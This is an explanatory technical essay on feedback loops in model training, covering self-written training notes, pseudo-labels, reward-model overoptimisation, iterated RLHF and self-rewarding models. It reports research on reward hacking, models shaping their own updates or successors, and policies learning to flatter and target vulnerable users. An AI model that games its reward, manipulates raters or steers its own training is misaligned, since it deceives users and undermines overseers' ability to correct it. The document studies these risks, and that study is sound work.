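The effect of repeated rounds depends on the checker. If it accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, each exact refit triples the odds of a correct answer. A model that starts at 20 per cent correct rises to 43, 69 and then 87 per cent over three rounds. If the checker were instead three times as likely to accept a wrong answer, perhaps because wrong answers were more persuasive, the first refit would lower the model to 8 per cent. If it accepted both equally often, the zero-gradient case would apply again. Some engineers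 use another model as the checker, which introduces other problems.

### Models that write their own training

A model can also write the material for its next update. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system with two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes about it, and the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on those notes. In the outer loop, the copy answers questions without seeing the passage. If the copy does well, the software trains the original model to write more notes like those. Accuracy was 33.5 per cent after training on the passages alone and 47.0 per cent after training on both the passages and SEAL's notes.

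Here a model does create a loss surface, because its notes are the inner loop's training data. That surface could have a minimum at the model's current parameters. For example, suppose the model has one parameter, θ = 0, and writes its own target t for the inner loss ½(θ − t)². If it writes t = 0, θ is already at the minimum, and the inner update leaves it unchanged.

The outer loop scores the result differently, as minus its squared distance from the correct value. Suppose the correct value is 1 and the inner update moves θ halfway to the target.

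| Target the model writes | θ after the update | Outer score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The model that protects itself from change gets the worst score in the table. The best target is 2 rather than the correct value, because the outer loop rewards whatever produces a good model after one inner update. As long as the test questions and the inner procedure stay the same, the outer score is a fixed function of the parameters that determine the notes, so training on it is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each action leads to a whole training run.

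This safeguard works only for what the outer test measures. Notes that taught the copy the passage would score just as well whether or not they also preserved some unrelated trait. If engineers kept the updated copies without testing them, the model's notes would determine its next parameters without any correction.

In other systems, a model both writes practice problems and solves them. If it were rewarded only for its success rate on these problems, it could raise its reward most easily by writing trivial ones. Designers can instead reward the problem-writer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, and use an external program to check the answers. The writer and the solver then have different objectives, as in the two-player games of the previous section, so their combined updates need not follow the slope of any single function.

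### Pseudo-labels and teacher copies

In image recognition, engineers often have many pictures but few labels. One remedy is to have the model label the rest and train it as if its most likely answers, called pseudo-labels, were correct. If the model gives a picture a 60 per cent chance of showing a cat, the pseudo-label is "cat", and training pushes that probability higher.

Although the target depends on the model, training follows the gradient of a fixed function. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the function is −log max(p, 1 − p), which peaks at p = ½ and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Except at the peak, small changes in θ don't change the label, so treating it as a constant gives the correct gradient. Training therefore raises the probability of whichever answer the model already gives the higher probability, even if the lead is slight or the answer is wrong, unless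 the labelled pictures counteract this. If the engineers used the probabilities themselves as targets, such as 60 per cent cat and 40 per cent dog, the gradient would be zero, by the same identity as before.

Another common arrangement uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs, while the teacher's parameters slowly move toward the student's. In BYOL, which learns from unlabelled images, the student receives one distorted version of an image and is trained to predict the teacher's output for another version, using a small extra network called a predictor. Training doesn't produce a useless network that gives the same output for every image, even though that would bring the loss to zero.

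Grill, Strub and colleagues introduced BYOL in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020). They point out that the teacher's updates do not follow the slope of the loss, and conjecture that there is no single loss that the student and teacher jointly descend.

For a toy version, the mixed-derivative test settles the matter. Let the student's output be θ, the predictor multiply it by q, and the teacher's output be ξ, with the loss

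½(qθ − ξ)²

The student descends this loss with ξ held fixed, so its slope for q is (qθ − ξ)θ, which changes at a rate of −θ as ξ changes. The teacher moves towards θ at a rate proportional to θ − ξ, which doesn't depend on q. If both updates descended a joint loss, the effect of ξ on q's slope would have to match the effect of q on ξ's slope, apart from a constant for the different step sizes. The first is −θ and the second is zero, so they match only if θ is zero. With very small steps from θ = ξ = 1 and q = ½, training ends at q = 1 with θ and ξ both about 1.32, well away from the useless solution in which both outputs are zero. This toy example has no images to learn from, so it shows only that this kind of training need not collapse to that solution.

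If engineers froze the teacher, the student would train on a fixed loss surface, as in distillation. Updating the teacher slowly is a compromise that moves the surface only a little at each step.

### From one generation to the next

A new model trained on a stored corpus has a fixed loss surface, even if an earlier model wrote part of the text. In that case, the earlier model helped shape the surface its successor trains on.

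People can carry a model's outputs into later training data without meaning to. Suppose a chatbot sometimes writes a certain kind of joke, and its users post those jokes online. The next model's training data then contain more jokes of that kind, and that model learns to tell them more often.

Whether such a habit fades or spreads depends on how much of the corpus comes from models. Suppose the jokes make up 1 per cent of human text, and people are three times as likely to share a model's output if it contains one. Assume also that each generation is trained on a completely new corpus and fits it exactly. If models write 10 per cent of each corpus, the share of jokes settles at about 1.3 per cent. If they write half, it settles at about 26 per cent. The results differ this much because, while the jokes are rare, models carry them into the next corpus at about 0.3 times their previous share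 in the first case and 1.5 times in the second. This factor is three times the models' share of the corpus.

A model would have great difficulty steering its successors in this way. The effects of a complicated plan would probably get lost among everything else that happens online, and people share amusing or striking things whether or not a model wrote them. Each new generation might also take a year, which would make the loop far slower than reinforcement learning. A more likely problem is imitation, since a later model can learn the characteristic mistakes of earlier ones from their text and reproduce them when a prompt resembles that text.

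Developers also generate training data directly with existing models, as the Olmo team did for fine-tuning. This leaves much less noise between one model's outputs and the next model's training. It is also easier to control, because the developers know which model wrote which text and can filter it, whereas they usually don't know this for web text. For that reason, Amin and colleagues assume that a learner can't tell machine-written text from human-written text. They mention review sites and court documents among the places where machine-written text has turned up.

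## Learned reward models

No program can check whether an essay is helpful, and people can't judge every answer a policy writes during training. Engineers therefore train a reward model, a network that predicts people's judgements, and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. While the reward model is frozen, the policy trains on a fixed objective, which includes the reward model's mistakes. If engineers refit the reward model to the policy's latest answers, the policy influences its own later objectives.

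### From comparisons to a reward

The usual data are comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the rewards of the two answers into a probability:

P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₁) − r(y₀)))

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its probability is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the comparisons are stored, this is ordinary supervised training on a fixed loss surface.

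Engineers then train the policy on the reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy, π₀:

r(y) − β log [π_θ(y) / π₀(y)]

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early example of this method, used the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid.

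The penalty makes the reward for an answer depend on θ. A policy gradient that treats this reward as a constant is still correct on average, because the term it leaves out is −β times the average of ∇log π_θ over the policy's own answers. That average is zero by the identity in the previous section. With r and π₀ frozen, the objective is a fixed function of θ, and training can follow its gradient.

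The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). Suppose the starting policy gives a bad answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point above all the others. The best policy gives the bad answer 0.7 per cent of the time with β = 0.5, and 96 per cent of the time with β = 0.1. The mistake was in the reward model before the policy's training began. Because the reward model is frozen, training can lead the policy to exploit existing errors but can't add new ones to the reward model.

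### Measuring over-optimisation

Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the reward model's scores, but by people's standards the answers improve only for a while and then often get worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this pattern overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

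They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between methods, and β is no longer the strength of the penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close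 to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, though it over-optimised by about the same amount. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

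Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline by themselves. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, selecting for a proxy score 2 points above average gives a gold score 1 point above average. The gold score rises by less than the proxy score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such errors as decision-dependent, because the policy's answers determine where the reward model extrapolates, even though the reward function itself stays the same.

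An initial improvement isn't guaranteed either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, in which the average true reward starts at about 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimisation gets stronger. If the proxy instead overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the beginning.

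Other kinds of training show the same rise and fall. Preference methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits their results, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run on medical questions in which the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The score on a separate test peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240, then fell, while the training measure kept rising to 72 per cent.

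How far should engineers let a policy move? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true improvement that is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. To make full use of the comparisons without over-optimising, K should grow in step with log M, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40 per cent.

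Their experiments used that range of comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. The predicted curve fitted well, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, and they used no human labels, so the rule still needs testing in ordinary training.

### Refitting the reward model

A policy with a single parameter x, the amount of detail in its answers, shows what changes when engineers refit the reward model. Suppose that people's true reward is x − x²/4, which is highest at x = 2, where it equals 1. The policy starts at x = 0, so people compare answers with x close to 0. The true reward rises at a rate of 1 there, so a linear reward model fitted to these comparisons predicts a reward of x.

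If engineers freeze this reward model and subtract a weak penalty of x²/8, training moves the policy toward the maximum of x − x²/8, at x = 4. The policy passes the true optimum at x = 2 on the way. At x = 4 the reward model predicts a reward of 4, but the true reward is 0, the same as at the start.

Now suppose the penalty is stronger, (x − x₀)²/2, where x₀ is the policy's position at the start of each round. After each round, the engineers collect new comparisons near the policy's position, refit the reward model and reset x₀ to that position. The first round takes the policy to x = 1, where the true reward rises at a rate of only ½. The second round's objective is ½x − ½(x − 1)², up to a constant, which peaks at 1.5. The third round ends at 1.75, and later rounds approach 2.

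Each round has a new surface, which depends on the policy's position. If the first round had ended at x = 3, the refitted reward model would have had a slope of −½, and the policy would have moved back towards 2. People's true preferences stay the same throughout.

Refitting and resetting x₀ have separate effects, which the table compares.

| Reward model | Penalty | Policy after each round | Eventual true reward |
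|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | x²/2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Frozen | (x − x₀)²/2, reset each round | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Falls without limit |
| Refitted | x²/2 | 1, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Refitted | (x − x₀)²/2, reset each round | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 1 |
| Refitted | (x − x₀)²/8, reset each round | 4, 0, 4 | 0 |

If engineers reset the penalty without refitting the reward model, the policy moves past the optimum one step at a time. If they refit without resetting, it stops short of the optimum, at about x = 0.67. When they do both, each round is one step of gradient ascent on the true reward, with a step size of 1 for the stronger penalty and 4 for the weaker one. The true reward's curvature has magnitude ½, so a step size of 4 is exactly the stability threshold, 2 divided by that magnitude, and the policy jumps back and forth forever.

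### Repeated refitting in practice

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of refitting. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the gains add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The score from a single round peaks at βd. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add βd log 4, for a total about 2.4 times as high. The paper warns that the formula must fail once the rounds are short enough, and it does not test the prediction.

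Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in place of people. The gap between the proxy score and the true score narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. At a KL divergence from the starting policy above about 200, the true score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth, whichever way the researchers combined the comparisons.

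Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest ones, as in the toy example, helped less.

Restarting from the original policy in each round also worked better than continuing from the latest one. In the toy example, by contrast, the policy has to keep its progress to reach the optimum, and it can always recover from a mistake. If it has reached x = 4, refitting with the stronger penalty takes it back to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25. Wolf and colleagues found that a language model that had over-optimised often couldn't recover, partly because its answers had become less varied. Restarting avoids this problem but limits how far the policy can improve.

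A refitted reward model may not stay accurate for long. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), refitting restored the reward model's agreement with an expert model's scores. But when the reward model learned only from numerical scores, the policy over-optimised again within 200 steps in every round. Reward models that also learned from the expert's written comments were more robust.

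### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

Engineers can also keep the reward model frozen and refresh only the answers, as Lanchantin and colleagues did in the instruction-following part of the DPO experiments described earlier. The same frozen reward model ranked the answers in both the offline and online versions, so the online versions' better results did not come from new human judgements.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training on four datasets, using the same loss function for both. The offline policies trained on stored pairs of answers. The online policies generated new answers and trained on rankings from a frozen preference model, which had been trained on the same stored pairs. Both kinds of policy eventually over-optimised, but the online policies reached higher peak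 performance on every dataset.

One test comes close to isolating the effect of a moving surface. It uses all the pairs from an online run as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Shuffling them gives every part of the dataset the same mixture of examples, so the surface stays fixed during training. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the ordinary offline data, except on one dataset, where they came close to the online result.

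So it usually mattered that the policy saw each pair at about the stage of training when it would have written those answers, though a small amount of shuffling did no harm. High-quality answers weren't enough, since a new policy trained offline on pairs from a finished online policy improved only slightly on its starting point.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) that fresh answers explain only part of the difference. Online methods also use a separate preference model, which judged new answers more accurately than a DPO policy did in the paper's experiments. Zhang et al. therefore trained such a model on the stored pairs and used its probabilities as targets for an offline policy. The results were comparable to those of DPO with new answers in each round, and training took about 42 per cent less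 time. Training on a fixed loss surface can therefore provide some of the benefit of online methods.

Tang and colleagues had also found that separate preference models are more accurate at telling good answers from bad ones, but among their offline policies, those that were more accurate at this did not write better answers. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues improved the targets that the policy learned from, not just its accuracy at telling good answers from bad ones.

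Training on fresh answers can work less well than training on stored ones. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of its starting level. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps finding answers that the external reward model overrates. In offline DPO, the reward model only scores answers collected before training starts.

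### When the policy is its own judge

In all these methods, the judge and the policy are separate networks. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model for both. The model wrote answers, scored them using a grading prompt, and trained with DPO on the resulting preferences. After three rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had improved at both following instructions and judging answers. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, it scored higher than several well-known systems of the time, including Claude 2 and an early GPT-4.

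The reward now depends on θ, because the judge shares its weights with the policy. If r_θ(y) is the model's score for its own answer, the slope of the average score has two parts:

∇J(θ) = Σ r_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇r_θ(y)

The first part comes from changing the answers and the second from changing the judge. The usual policy-gradient update treats each score as a constant, so it omits the second part, much as ordinary retraining omits a model's effect on its data. DPO also omits the second part because it treats the chosen and rejected answers as fixed.

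The two parts can point in opposite directions. Suppose a model with one parameter θ produces answer A with probability σ(θ) and answer B otherwise. As a judge, it gives A a score of θ and B a score of 0. At θ = −0.5, it produces A 38 per cent of the time. The usual update follows a slope of about −0.12, which lowers θ and makes A rarer. The omitted part, which comes from the change in A's score, is about 0.38, so the full slope is about 0.26. Following the full slope would raise θ, making A more common and increasing its score.

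Leaving out the second part therefore helps, because training then does not directly reward the model for becoming a lenient judge. Choosing the run with the best score would bring that incentive back, as in the biased-coin example. The usual update still has the weakness of reinforcing the judge's initial preference. In the example, A becomes steadily more common if θ starts above 0 and steadily rarer if θ starts below 0, regardless of which answer is better.

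Freezing the judge removes the omitted term. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), one comparison method uses a frozen copy of the starting model to decide whether each of the policy's answers is correct, so the objective is fixed, as with any other frozen reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead uses a reward model that adapts to the policy's internal activations as they change. This is meant to stop the policy from exploiting a fixed pattern in the reward model, such as high scores for apologies, but it makes the reward depend on θ again.

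Some rewards use the model's own answers without a judge. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) mentions several, including majority voting, which rewards an answer for matching the model's most common answer. If there are two possible answers and the model gives one with probability p, the average reward in a large group is the larger of p and 1 − p. As with pseudo-labels, training follows a fixed function and strengthens whichever answer the model already gives more often.

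*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training, including for a simplified class of models. But such training can fail badly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems while suppressing their step-by-step reasoning, with rewards from a judge that could not see the correct answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, but only 20 per cent were correct.

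Shared weights can't be the whole explanation, because judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers. Even when judges from three families all had to agree, they accepted 55 per cent of the errors. The gap between a judge's approval rate and the true accuracy cannot exceed the policy's error rate, so the danger is greatest on tasks where the policy is usually wrong. Differences in error rate between tasks may partly explain Yuan and colleagues' gains and Zhou's failure.

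### When answers change the raters

Human raters can misjudge answers, and a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. If raters always fall for the same trick, their mistake is an error in a fixed reward, like an error in a frozen reward model. The reward is no longer fixed if the model's answers change how people judge later ones.

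Suppose a user rates two answers in a conversation. An accurate answer gets 0.6. A flattering answer gets only 0.5, but afterwards the user gives any answer 0.9. Two accurate answers total 1.2, and flattery followed by an accurate answer totals 1.4. If each conversation is one episode with a new user, the expected return is still a fixed function of θ, because users' response to flattery is part of the environment. The policy gradient includes the effect of the first answer on the second rating, so reinforcement learning would favour flattery directly, without any change in the surface.

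*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested this kind of training with simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. If manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.5, targeting 2 per cent of users raises the average by only 0.01, but if the model can recognise them, no loss in other users' ratings offsets that gain. The experiment shows what models can learn from this training when such users exist, but not how easily a model could manipulate real people, or how many of them.

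If the same people keep rating answers after an episode ends, the change in their judgement carries over, like the switch in the section on reinforcement learning. Later policies then train on a surface that the earlier policy's answers helped to change. As with the messages between episodes that Ngo described, standard algorithms would not directly reinforce this longer-term influence. A frozen reward model prevents the influence during training, because no person sees the new answers. Refitting the reward model on new comparisons from the same raters makes it possible again.

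*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models such cases, in which an AI system's actions can change a person's reward function and the same event can have different values before and after. In the flattery example, the flattering conversation scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 under the user's original standards, less than the 1.2 for two accurate answers, but the changed standards favour flattery. Engineers have to decide which standards count, and using the original ones has a drawback because people also change their minds for good reasons. The paper compares eight ways of defining the objective and finds that each either fails to rule out undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.
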